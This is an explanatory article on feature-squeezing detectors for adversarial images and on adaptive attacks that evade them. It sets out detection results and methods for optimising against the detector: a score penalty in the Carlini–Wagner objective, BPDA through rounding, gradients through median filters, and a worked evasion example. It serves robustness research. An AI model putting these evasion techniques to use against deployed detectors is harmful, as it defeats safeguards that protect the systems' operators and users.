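# Adaptive attacks on adversarial-example detectors built from input squeezing

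## What is an input-squeezing detector, and when is an attack on it adaptive?

An input-squeezing detector protects an image classifier from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. It runs the classifier on the incoming image and on simplified copies of it, for example with fewer shades of colour or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The best-known such detector is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) and presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2018. It caught most of the attacks made without taking it into account, but far fewer of those designed with it in mind. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution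 Samples* (2025) counts it among the most established detectors that filter the input, but notes that attackers can design attacks to evade such methods.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distances

The classifiers are neural networks. A network takes the pixel values of an image, each scaled to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. For instance, logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.6%. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and g(x) is the vector of probabilities that the network assigns to an image x.

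To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an image x that the network classifies correctly and searches for a nearby image x′ that it misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because the network must output a class the attacker chose. "Nearby" means that the distance between x and x′ stays within a perturbation budget, usually written ε. This distance stands in for the more important question of whether a person would still see the original object, because human perception is hard to model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes resemblance to a valid input in its definition of an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering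 with its training.

Four distances recur, all computed from the list of differences between the two images. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. If an attacker alters four pixels of a 28×28 image by 0.5 each, L0 is 4, L1 is 2, L2 is 1 and L∞ is 0.5. If the attacker instead shifts all 784 pixels by 0.05, the norms are 784, 39.2, 1.4 and 0.05. The four-pixel change is smaller than the other by every measure except L∞, by which it is ten times larger. Most attacks on images work under an L0, L2 or L∞ limit. Feature squeezing uses the L1 norm to compare probability vectors.

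Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, 10,000 of them set aside for testing. CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. ImageNet is much larger and closer to ordinary photography, with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues scaled these images to 224×224 pixels. The networks they defended correctly classified 99.43% of MNIST test images and 94.84% of CIFAR-10 test images, but their ImageNet model, a small one designed for mobile phones, ranked the correct class first only 68.36% of the time.

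### Three ways to squeeze an image

Feature squeezing is based on the idea that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs. People read a digit in pure black and white as easily as one in 256 shades of grey, but the network responds to all 256 shades, so an attacker can hide a perturbation in the extra detail. A squeezer removes some of this detail, so that many slightly different images become identical. Xu and colleagues say that for a squeezer to help with detection, it should undo the effect of the perturbation on an adversarial example and leave the prediction on a legitimate image roughly unchanged.

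Their simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that encode each pixel (or each colour channel of a pixel). To reduce a value x to i bits, it computes

round(x(2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1).

With i = 3 this leaves eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. A pixel at 0.40, multiplied by 7, gives 2.8, which rounds to 3 and becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If an attacker has raised that pixel to 0.45, the product is 3.15, which also rounds to 3, so squeezing removes the change. Raising it to 0.51 would give 3.57, which rounds to 4, the next level. With i = 1 only black and white remain, with the cutoff at 0.5, so a pixel below 0.20 or above 0.80 comes out the same even after a change of 0.30. This suits MNIST very well, because most of its pixels are already close to black or white. Colour photographs tolerate less squeezing, because people can see the loss below four bits per channel.

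The median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A single white speck in a black region disappears because the median there is black, while the edges of larger shapes mostly survive. A 2×2 window has no central pixel, so Xu and colleagues treat the lower right one as the centre. They take the greater of the two middle values as the median, and fill the window at the border of the image by mirroring. The filter makes adjacent pixels more alike without reducing the number of pixels or, strictly speaking, the number of shades.

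Non-local means also averages, but over similar patches rather than neighboring pixels. For each small patch, it searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the original with their weighted mean. If the noise averages to zero, it cancels, and the structure the patches share remains. A setting written as "13-3-2" means a search area of 13×13 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues did not use this squeezer on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

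All of these operations lower the network's accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy falls from 94.84% to 89.29% with the 2×2 median filter, to 91.18% with non-local means at 11-3-4, and to 94.55% with rounding to five bits. Detectors use more than one operation because they remove different kinds of change. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that reducing colour depth eliminates small changes to many pixels, and smoothing eliminates large changes to a few. Rounding therefore suits attacks with a tight L∞ budget, and the median filter suits those with a tight L0 budget.

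### Why a squeezer alone is a poor defence

Xu and colleagues advise against the simpler defence of classifying only the squeezed version of each image, because an attacker can exploit the squeezing. In their example, the defence rounds every pixel to one bit. The attacker takes any black-and-white picture, such as a handwritten 7, and builds a new image with 0.51 wherever the picture is white and 0.49 wherever it is black. A person sees a uniform grey square, but the squeezer rounds 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0, so the network receives the original 7.

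Each pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.01, so the image's L∞ distance from a blank grey square is 0.01, and its L2 distance over 784 pixels is 0.28. An ordinary 8-bit file can store the two shades, as 125 and 130 out of 255. Rounding turns the difference of 0.02 between them into a difference of 1. A squeezer erases changes far from the cutoff but magnifies them close to it, so an attacker who knows the cutoff can place pixels near it.

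The example also marks a limit to the argument from surplus detail. Going from 256 shades to two shrinks the range of each pixel by a factor of 128, and the number of possible MNIST-sized images by a factor of 2^5488. That is an enormous reduction, yet every one of the remaining black-and-white images is still within the attacker's reach, and from a grey starting point all of them are equally close. (The grey square is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, since it doesn't start from a correctly classified digit. What it demonstrates is control over the squeezer's output.)

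Comparing the network's predictions on the two versions exposes this trick. The original is a grey blur and the squeezed copy is a clear 7, so the predictions will almost certainly differ. Xu and colleagues therefore propose squeezers as parts of a detector rather than as defences on their own.

### The score, the maximum and the threshold

For one squeezer, the detector computes the L1 score

‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁,

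the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability vectors. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 on the original and 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01 on the squeezed copy, the score is 0.90 + 0.90 + 0 = 1.80. Identical predictions score 0. The maximum of 2 needs complete certainty both times, about different classes. Half the score is the amount of probability that has moved from some classes to others, here 0.90, and this makes thresholds easier to interpret. The score can also come apart from the predicted label: when two classes are nearly tied, a shift from 0.51 against 0.49 to 0.49 against 0.51 changes the label and scores only 0.04.

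A joint detector applies several squeezers, computes a score for each and keeps the largest. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming, and they expected the squeezer that worked best against it to produce the highest score. However, the maximum also raises scores on legitimate images, because it selects the squeezer that damages each image most. Their joint detector for MNIST combines 1-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter. For CIFAR-10 it combines 5-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means at 13-3-2, so every image passes through the network four times. An earlier version, which He and colleagues describe, took the largest L1 distance between any two of the three outputs (original, rounded, smoothed), including the distance between the two squeezed copies. For the same image and squeezers, that score is always at least as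 high as the later one, and can be up to twice as high.

The detector rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set this threshold using only legitimate images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. They did this instead of choosing the threshold that best separated legitimate images from known attacks because most real traffic is benign, and a detector that raises many false alarms would be useless even if it were accurate on a balanced test set. Training therefore requires no adversarial examples, and the threshold isn't fitted to any particular attack. However, the threshold depends on few images. For MNIST, they used half of 1,000 legitimate images for this step, so roughly 25 images determine where the top 5% begins.

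The resulting thresholds are 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. The MNIST threshold is so low because squeezing hardly changes the predictions on legitimate digits. The detector can therefore flag an MNIST input when as little as 0.15% of the probability moves between classes, compared with about 57% on CIFAR-10.

Later papers have changed these settings. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses feature squeezing as a baseline, with a 2×2 median filter as the only squeezer and a false-positive rate of 20%, four times the original target. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that answer questions about images. Its score measures the change in how well the model's answers match the correct ones when the input changes. A deployed detector doesn't have the correct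 answers, so this score is more useful for research than for detecting attacks in practice. A result for "feature squeezing" therefore applies to the particular squeezers, score and threshold used.

### What the attacker knows

A static attack is made without regard to the detector, but the name can mislead because the attacker isn't necessarily ignorant. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the static attacker has full access to the trained network, including everything needed to compute gradients (how the output changes as each pixel changes), and lacks only the knowledge that there is a detector. In the slides for their conference talk, Xu and colleagues call this adversary "oblivious", which is perhaps the better word. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call it a zero-knowledge adversary. They consider it the weakest of their threat models, which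 any defence should handle easily, since a detector that fails against this adversary will also fail against better-informed ones.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and uses that knowledge to defeat it. Against feature squeezing, full knowledge means knowing the network, the squeezers, their settings and the detection threshold. Carlini and Wagner call this perfect knowledge. They also define an intermediate case, limited knowledge, in which the attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but doesn't have the trained detector. Such an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope the same adversarial examples fool the original, since they often transfer between models. Full knowledge is a generous assumption, and NIST gives the usual reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case. NIST places adaptive attacks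 in this full-knowledge, or white-box, setting and describes them as attacks for which the attacker's knowledge of the mitigations is explicitly tracked.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define adaptive attacks as those "specifically designed to target a given defense". By that definition, someone who reads the detector's source code and then runs a standard attack unchanged is still using a static attack. Some cases are less clear. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) takes existing attacks and increases their strength until they get past the joint detector, but adds no term for the detector to the attack. The distinction is clear enough in most experiments on feature squeezing, because the attacker either optimises against the detector's score or doesn't.

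### Two conditions on one image

An attacker facing an undefended network only has to cause a wrong prediction. If the network has a detector, the altered image must also pass it. Joint success means finding an image x′, within the perturbation budget, that the network misclassifies and whose joint score does not exceed the threshold. Neither condition is hard to meet alone. An unaltered photograph passes the detector about 95% of the time by construction, and a static attack can produce the misclassification.

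Together they are harder, because the misclassification has to persist after squeezing. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.0029, both squeezed copies must receive practically the same wrong prediction as the original. The CIFAR-10 threshold allows larger differences. Suppose the network gives the wrong class 0.75 and the right class 0.25 on the original, and the reverse on a squeezed copy. The squeezer has restored the correct answer, but the score is only 1.0, which is below the threshold. If the other squeezers score no higher, the detector accepts the image with its wrong label.

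The same image must both fool the network and pass the detector, so separate success rates for the two don't determine how often an attack succeeds. If 60 of 100 altered images fool the network and 60 of the 100 pass the detector, anywhere from 20 to 60 could do both. Xu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by computing their main detection rate only over images that fooled the network (for a targeted attack, only those the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class) and counting failed attempts separately. If 80 of 100 attempts fool the network and the detector rejects 60 of those 80, the detection rate is 75% and 20% of attempts succeed against both.

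## How well do these detectors catch attacks that ignore them?

Feature squeezing catches most static attacks, but its detection rate varies widely with the attack and with how many false alarms the defender accepts. The main evidence is a test that Xu and colleagues presented in 2018, which used eleven attacks and the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks described above.

### The test of 2018

Three of the attacks were untargeted. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

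x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(g(x), y)),

where J is the loss and y the correct class. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in several smaller steps and trims the total change to at most ε per pixel after each one. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat and looks for the shortest way across one.

Four methods produced the targeted attacks. Each was run once towards the next class in the list and once towards the class the network considered least likely. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) makes large changes to the few pixels that most increase the target class's score. The three Carlini/Wagner (CW) attacks, for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, use numerical optimisation to find a very small change that makes the network predict the target class. The CW attacks are much slower than the gradient methods. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version took 225 seconds per image,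 while FGSM took 0.02 seconds.

For each dataset, every attack started from the first 100 images that the network classified correctly. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce confident wrong predictions, since unconfident ones would be easy to reject, and rounded the results to 8 bits per channel so that each was a valid image. They left out DeepFool on MNIST, where its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it ran out of memory. This gave 1,000 adversarial images for MNIST, 1,100 for CIFAR-10 and 900 for ImageNet, and they added an equal number of legitimate images to each collection. They used a random half of each collection to set the threshold and the other half to measure detection, so the rate for any single attack comes from only about 50 images.

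The joint detectors gave these results, with the next-class target before the slash and the least-likely target after it:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, L∞ | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| CW, L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% |
| CW, L0 | 91.1% / 93.8% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
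| JSMA | 100% / 100% | 83.7% / 88.5% | – |
| All successful examples | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positives | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

The ImageNet detector exceeded its 5% false-positive target, so its detection rate isn't directly comparable with the one for CIFAR-10. The detectors also rejected 20% to 25% of the adversarial examples that failed to fool the network. Xu and colleagues count this as a benefit because it can reveal an attacker who is still searching for one that works.

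Xu and colleagues used adversarial examples to choose the squeezers, though not to set the threshold. They tried several combinations and reported the one with the best results across these attacks, so the overall detection rates are probably a little higher than they would be on new attacks.

Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding alone caught 90.3% and the joint detector caught 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter alone caught 83.6%, less than one percentage point below the joint detector. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding restored the correct label on none of the CW L0 images. Used alone as a detector, it still flagged about 56% of the successful ones, because its threshold of 0.0005 is so low that even a tiny shift in probability exceeds it.

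### Which attacks get through

The average detection rate for CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven are CW attacks, and the detector caught at least 98% of each. The plain average over the other five is about 65%. FGSM, the oldest of these five and the one that needs the least computation, evaded the detector most often. Its published detection rate of 20.8% is consistent with 10 detections out of 48 successful examples, and BIM's 55% with 22 out of 40. The exact rates are uncertain with samples this small, but the gap between FGSM and the CW attacks is far too large to be chance.

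The detection rate counts only images that fooled the network, so multiplying the share of images that fooled the network by the share of those that the detector missed gives an estimate of how often an attack beats both. FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images and the detector missed 79% of those, so it beat both on about 67% of attempts. The same calculation gives about 41% for BIM and 2% or less for the CW L∞ attack. An attacker using FGSM could have achieved that 67% without knowing about feature squeezing, in a fiftieth of a second per image, by changing each pixel value by about 4/255.

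Xu and colleagues found this surprising. They suspected that FGSM and BIM evade detection because they make larger perturbations than the more advanced attacks, while the squeezers are best at removing small ones. The distances they report support this explanation for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's average L2 distance was 0.86, against 0.45 to 0.53 for the CW L∞ attack. BIM's perturbations were smaller than the CW L∞ attack's in both L2 (0.37) and L∞ (0.008 against 0.012 to 0.014), but the detector missed 45% of BIM's successful examples.

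A better explanation may be what each attack does with its budget. A CW attack looks for the smallest change that gives the wrong answer, so there is little to spare when a squeezer removes part of it. BIM goes on raising the loss within its budget. The accuracy figures fit this account: after the 2×2 median filter, the CIFAR-10 network classified about 85% of the CW L∞ images correctly, but only 56% of the BIM images and 38% of the FGSM images. In an earlier short paper, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, made a similar point themselves, writing that the CW attacks' success at changing as little as possible is part of what makes squeezing so effective against them. (Later work tested the idea directly by running CW attacks at higher confidence.)

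FGSM did much worse on MNIST, where the detector caught every successful example even though the attack changed pixels by about 0.30. Rounding to one bit removes a change of that size from most MNIST pixels. The attack also fooled the undefended MNIST network only 46% of the time.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the 3.98% false-positive rate measured on MNIST would produce about 40 false alarms for every adversarial example the detector caught. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through.

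In their short 2017 paper, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold differently, using the one that best separated legitimate from adversarial images in the training half. They used only the 2×2 median filter and tested it on targeted and untargeted versions of the three CW attacks, with 1,000 starting images per dataset. The attacks were static and had no fixed perturbation budget, since they minimise the size of the change. On MNIST, the detector caught 99.3% of the adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 1.73%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.3% but also rejected 20.27% of legitimate images.

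Flagging one legitimate image in five is a very high false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues blamed the CIFAR-10 network, which classified only 78.3% of the first 1,000 test images correctly. When a network has low confidence in its predictions on ordinary photographs, squeezing the photographs changes those predictions, so legitimate images score as high as adversarial ones. The 2018 test used a stronger CIFAR-10 network, with 94.84% accuracy, which allowed a much lower false-positive rate. A weak network may also partly explain the 8.33% false-positive rate on ImageNet.

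The 2018 paper also compares feature squeezing with MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, at much stricter settings. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce legitimate images, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after an image passes through it. It therefore works much like feature squeezing, but with a learned filter instead of a fixed one. Xu and colleagues ran MagNet on their own networks and adversarial examples, then raised feature squeezing's thresholds until both methods had the same false-positive rate. The attacks were the static ones described above.

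At a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.75% of successful adversarial examples and MagNet caught 95.61%. At a rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%. For feature squeezing, cutting false positives to a tenth on MNIST raised the share of missed attacks from about 2% to 21%, and cutting them to about a quarter on CIFAR-10 raised it from 15% to 38%. Xu and colleagues called MagNet's MNIST results impressive, but noted that it takes more resources to train and that an attacker who knows the defence can compute gradients through all of it.

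### Feature squeezing as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use feature squeezing as a baseline, and the detection rates they report for it are much lower and less consistent. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) proposes a detector that raises an alarm when two ways of comparing an image with typical members of each class disagree. It was compared with feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, using static attacks with an L∞ budget of 2/255. Feature squeezing detected 100% of images from projected gradient descent (PGD, which is BIM from a random starting point), 5% from FGSM and 14% from a CW attack. The best version of the KoALA detector caught 69% to 74% of the images from each attack.

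The low rate for FGSM agrees with the 2018 test, but the rates for CW and PGD do not. In 2018 the joint detector caught nearly every CW example and only about half of the BIM examples. The difference is hard to explain because Li and Shoukry give neither a threshold nor a false-positive rate for feature squeezing. Their detection rate also counts images that the attack failed to turn into errors, which feature squeezing is unlikely to flag. Counting these images could lower the CW rate, but it makes the 100% rate on PGD more puzzling, because their undefended network still classified about 46% of the PGD images correctly. All the feature-squeezing figures are whole percentages, so the test may have used only about 100 images. The results are good evidence that detection varies sharply between attacks, but the rate for any one attack remains uncertain.

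*Provable Adversarial Detection* tests feature squeezing against more attacks, again on CIFAR-10, with the single median filter and 20% false-positive rate mentioned earlier. None of these attacks was adapted to feature squeezing, since the paper's adaptive tests targeted only its own detector, and each attack ran at its own settings. Feature squeezing distinguished legitimate from adversarial images with 86.0% accuracy for the CW attack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM, the same order as in 2018. Because these accuracies also count legitimate images, they are not detection rates, and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50% on an evenly divided test set.

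Accuracy was close to that level for several attacks that do not add the fine noise squeezers remove: 50.0% for changes to an image's frequencies, 51.7% for blurring and 52.7% for rotation. A median filter does little to an image that is already blurred, so the predictions before and after filtering agree even if both are wrong. On three attacks published in 2023 and 2024, feature squeezing had F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.62, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Rejecting every image would give an F1 score of 0.67 on a test set in which half the images are attacks.

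The lowest detection rates come from a different kind of model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* adapts feature squeezing to this model. At a 5% false-positive rate and an L∞ budget of 2/255, the detector caught between 2.4% and 14.7% of the images from four attacks, none of them optimised against the squeezers. For two of the attacks it caught less than 3%, so it flagged those adversarial images less often than harmless ones.

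The paper's own attack, FATA, is meant to cause errors only after the model discards part of its internal representation of the image to save computation. The detector examined the model before that step, when the model's accuracy was still 96.3% of normal, so there was little to detect. Another attack, CAGE, cut accuracy to 36.6% of normal, but the detector still caught only 14.7% of its images, partly because the score does not flag an answer that is wrong both before and after squeezing.

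## How does an attacker optimise against the detector?

The adaptive attacks on feature squeezing build on the Carlini/Wagner L2 attack, which the detectors caught almost every time in its static form. That attack already balances keeping the change small against causing a wrong prediction. To beat the detector, it must also keep the L1 score low on every squeezed copy.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

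The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network assign x + δ to a target class t. Gradient descent cannot use the condition "the network predicts t" directly, because a label either flips or stays put and gives no hint of direction beforehand. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) replaces the condition with a loss that falls gradually, and minimises

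‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. The second is a constant weight c times the misclassification loss

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ ),

where Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i. The difference inside the brackets is the amount by which the target trails the strongest other class. If the right class has a logit of 5 and the target a logit of 2, f is 3, and any change that closes the gap reduces it. With the confidence margin κ at 0, f stops falling once the two are level, and the optimiser then has only the distance left to reduce.

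Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst produced images with about three times as much distortion as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near a legitimate image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so a weight large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. Logits change much more evenly during the search.

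The choice of c matters for the same reason. At c = 0 the optimiser leaves the original image unchanged. If c is very large, it takes the steps that lower f fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c for which the attack still fools the network. They find it by trying 20 values in a modified binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, also describes a binary search, which stops if c passes an upper limit.

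Like the attacks they build on, the adaptive attacks keep pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which can take any value. The attacker must also round the result, because a stored image has only 256 levels per channel, and check that it still works.

### What the threshold requires

Suppose the network is certain of the wrong class t on the altered image, so that its probability vector has a 1 for t and 0 everywhere else. On a squeezed copy it gives t the probability q_t, and the other classes share the remaining 1 − q_t. The difference for class t is then 1 − q_t. The differences for the other classes add up to another 1 − q_t, because each of them started from 0. The L1 score is therefore

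2(1 − q_t),

and the image passes a threshold T if every squeezed copy has q_t ≥ 1 − T/2. The same requirement can be expressed as a lead in logits over the strongest other class on the squeezed copy:

| Detector | Threshold | Smallest q_t that passes | Lead needed, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 0.9986 | 6.5 to 8.7 |
| MNIST, earlier version | 0.3076 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 0.43 | −0.3 to 1.9 |

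The lower figure for the lead applies when one rival class holds all the remaining probability, and the higher figure applies when the other nine classes share it equally. A negative lead means the target class may be less probable than a rival.

If the network is less than certain on the altered image, the attacker must keep each class's probability on the image within T/2 (0.00145 on MNIST) of its probability on any squeezed copy. They could try to match middling probabilities that closely, say 0.700 and 0.701, but it is easier to push the probability of one class towards 1 on the image and every copy, because the softmax is nearly flat there. With two classes, for example, the score is below 0.0001 even if that class leads by 10 logits on the image and 20 on a copy.

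### Adding the detector to the objective

Writing s(x′) for the joint score, the attacker can extend the objective to

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x′) + λ · max(0, s(x′) − T).

The new term is zero when the image passes the detector and otherwise grows with the amount by which the score exceeds T. λ sets the weight of this term relative to the other two, so the attacker now has two weights to search over instead of one. An attacker who knows that a threshold exists but not its value can drop T and minimise the score itself.

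The joint score is the maximum of the squeezers' scores, so its gradient comes only from the squeezer with the highest score at that moment. Lowering that score can raise another, and the optimiser may alternate between them. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem in their L∞ attack, where penalising only the largest pixel change made the search oscillate between two poor solutions. They solved it by penalising every change above a limit. Here, the attacker can similarly add up the amounts by which the squeezers' scores exceed T.

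The other weakness is saturation. A typical static example makes the network almost certain of t on the altered image and almost certain of the right class on the squeezed copies, so its score is close to 2. Because both softmax outputs are saturated, small changes to the pixels hardly move the score, and the optimiser starts with almost no gradient. Applying the misclassification loss f to the logits of the squeezed copies as well as the image gives a much better gradient. An attack that makes the network confident of t on every version also has a low score, because the L1 distance between two predictions cannot exceed 2η if both give t a probability of at least 1 − η.

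The first published attack on feature squeezing comes close to this second method. Warren He and colleagues ran the network on the altered image and on its median-filtered copy, and gave the optimiser equally weighted gradients from both. They used the L1 score only as a filter, computing it with the rounded copy included and keeping adversarial examples that scored below the threshold. Xu and colleagues, who adapted the attack code for their own tests, instead describe it as the Carlini/Wagner attack with a penalty on the L1 distance. Both designs aim to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, but the attack as He and colleagues describe it does not use the gradient of the score.

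### Getting a gradient through the squeezers

He and colleagues left the rounded copy out of the gradient because rounding removes the gradient. Under 1-bit rounding, pixels at 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so the derivative there is 0. At the cutoff, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so a zero derivative at the rounding step makes the whole product zero, and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change that pixel.

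He and colleagues optimise against the same network without the rounding step, and check after each step whether the rounded version of the current image is misclassified too. They repeat the search from several random perturbations of the original, since different starting points lead to different solutions, and keep the successful image with the smallest L2 distance. By their own description, the method relies on the optimiser happening to find images that are still misclassified after rounding, with no guarantee that it will. Xu and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary L2 attack.

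In an appendix, He and colleagues try a more systematic search, called Gumbel-softmax reparameterisation. The optimiser adjusts the probability of each level a pixel could take after rounding, rather than the pixel's value. With one bit, the levels are black and white. It then draws an image from these distributions. An ordinary random draw would block the gradient just as rounding does, so the method adds random noise to each level's score and applies a softmax. The result is close to choosing a single level but still changes smoothly with the scores, so the optimiser can use the network's gradient to make white more likely for one pixel and less likely for another.

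This search runs directly over rounded images, so it doesn't depend on chance at the rounding step. But it always produces fully rounded images, and rounding to one bit alone moves an average MNIST digit by an L2 distance of about 2.6. The images it found were further from the originals than those found with restarts. An attacker doesn't need to submit a rounded image, because a pixel only has to be on the right side of the cutoff.

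*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a more general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the output from the image, and the backward pass calculates how the output depends on each pixel. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, including the rounding, and replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass.

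The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which treats rounding as though it returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable if rounded images resemble the originals, as they do on MNIST. The attacker rounds the image, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one:

∇ₓ g(r(x)) at x′ ≈ ∇ₓ g(x) at r(x′),

where r is the rounding. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients. Over many steps the errors matter less, because the direction is right often enough.

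Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth stand-in in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well than using it only in the backward pass, and against one defence it did not work at all. An attack that never runs the real operation optimises against a slightly different network and gets no correction when the two disagree. The substitute used by He and colleagues has the same drawback, since it omits the rounding from both passes, which may partly explain why their attack needed restarts and a separate check.

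The median filter is much easier to attack, because its output is always one of the pixels in its window. Take a 2×2 window with the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the output is the greater of the two middle values, 0.6. If the attacker raises that pixel by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01, so the derivative is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the other three. These derivatives change only when a different pixel becomes the output, for instance when the 0.4 rises above the 0.6. Each pixel away from the border belongs to four windows, so it may receive a gradient from several of them, or from none if it isn't the median in any. At a given step some pixels receive no gradient, but enough others do that He and colleagues could make the filter part of the model they attacked, although they had to write their own version for TensorFlow, the software they used.

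Non-local means is a weighted average of patches, so in principle it does not prevent gradient-based optimisation. But Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST because they had no TensorFlow version of the filter, which their detectors for colour images used. An attacker could get around this by running the existing filter on the forward pass and using BPDA on the backward pass.

### An example with two pixels

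A network with two pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Let

P(B) = sigmoid(10(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so that the network predicts B when the pixels add up to more than 0.8. The detector has one squeezer, 1-bit rounding, and a threshold of 0.3. With two classes the L1 score is twice the change in P(B).

| | Image | P(B) | Squeezed copy | P(B) on copy | L1 score | L2 distortion |
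|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.02 | (0, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Static attack | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.73 | (0, 0) | 0.0003 | 1.46 | 0.354 |
| Adaptive attack | (0.52, 0.45) | 0.85 | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.406 |

The static attack brightens both pixels equally, which is the shortest way to class B. Neither pixel reaches 0.5, so rounding sends both back to 0. The squeezed copy then looks even more like class A than the original did, and the detector rejects the image. The adaptive attack brightens the first pixel by another 0.07, just past the cutoff. Rounding now turns that pixel into 1, and the squeezed copy supports class B slightly more strongly than the altered image does.

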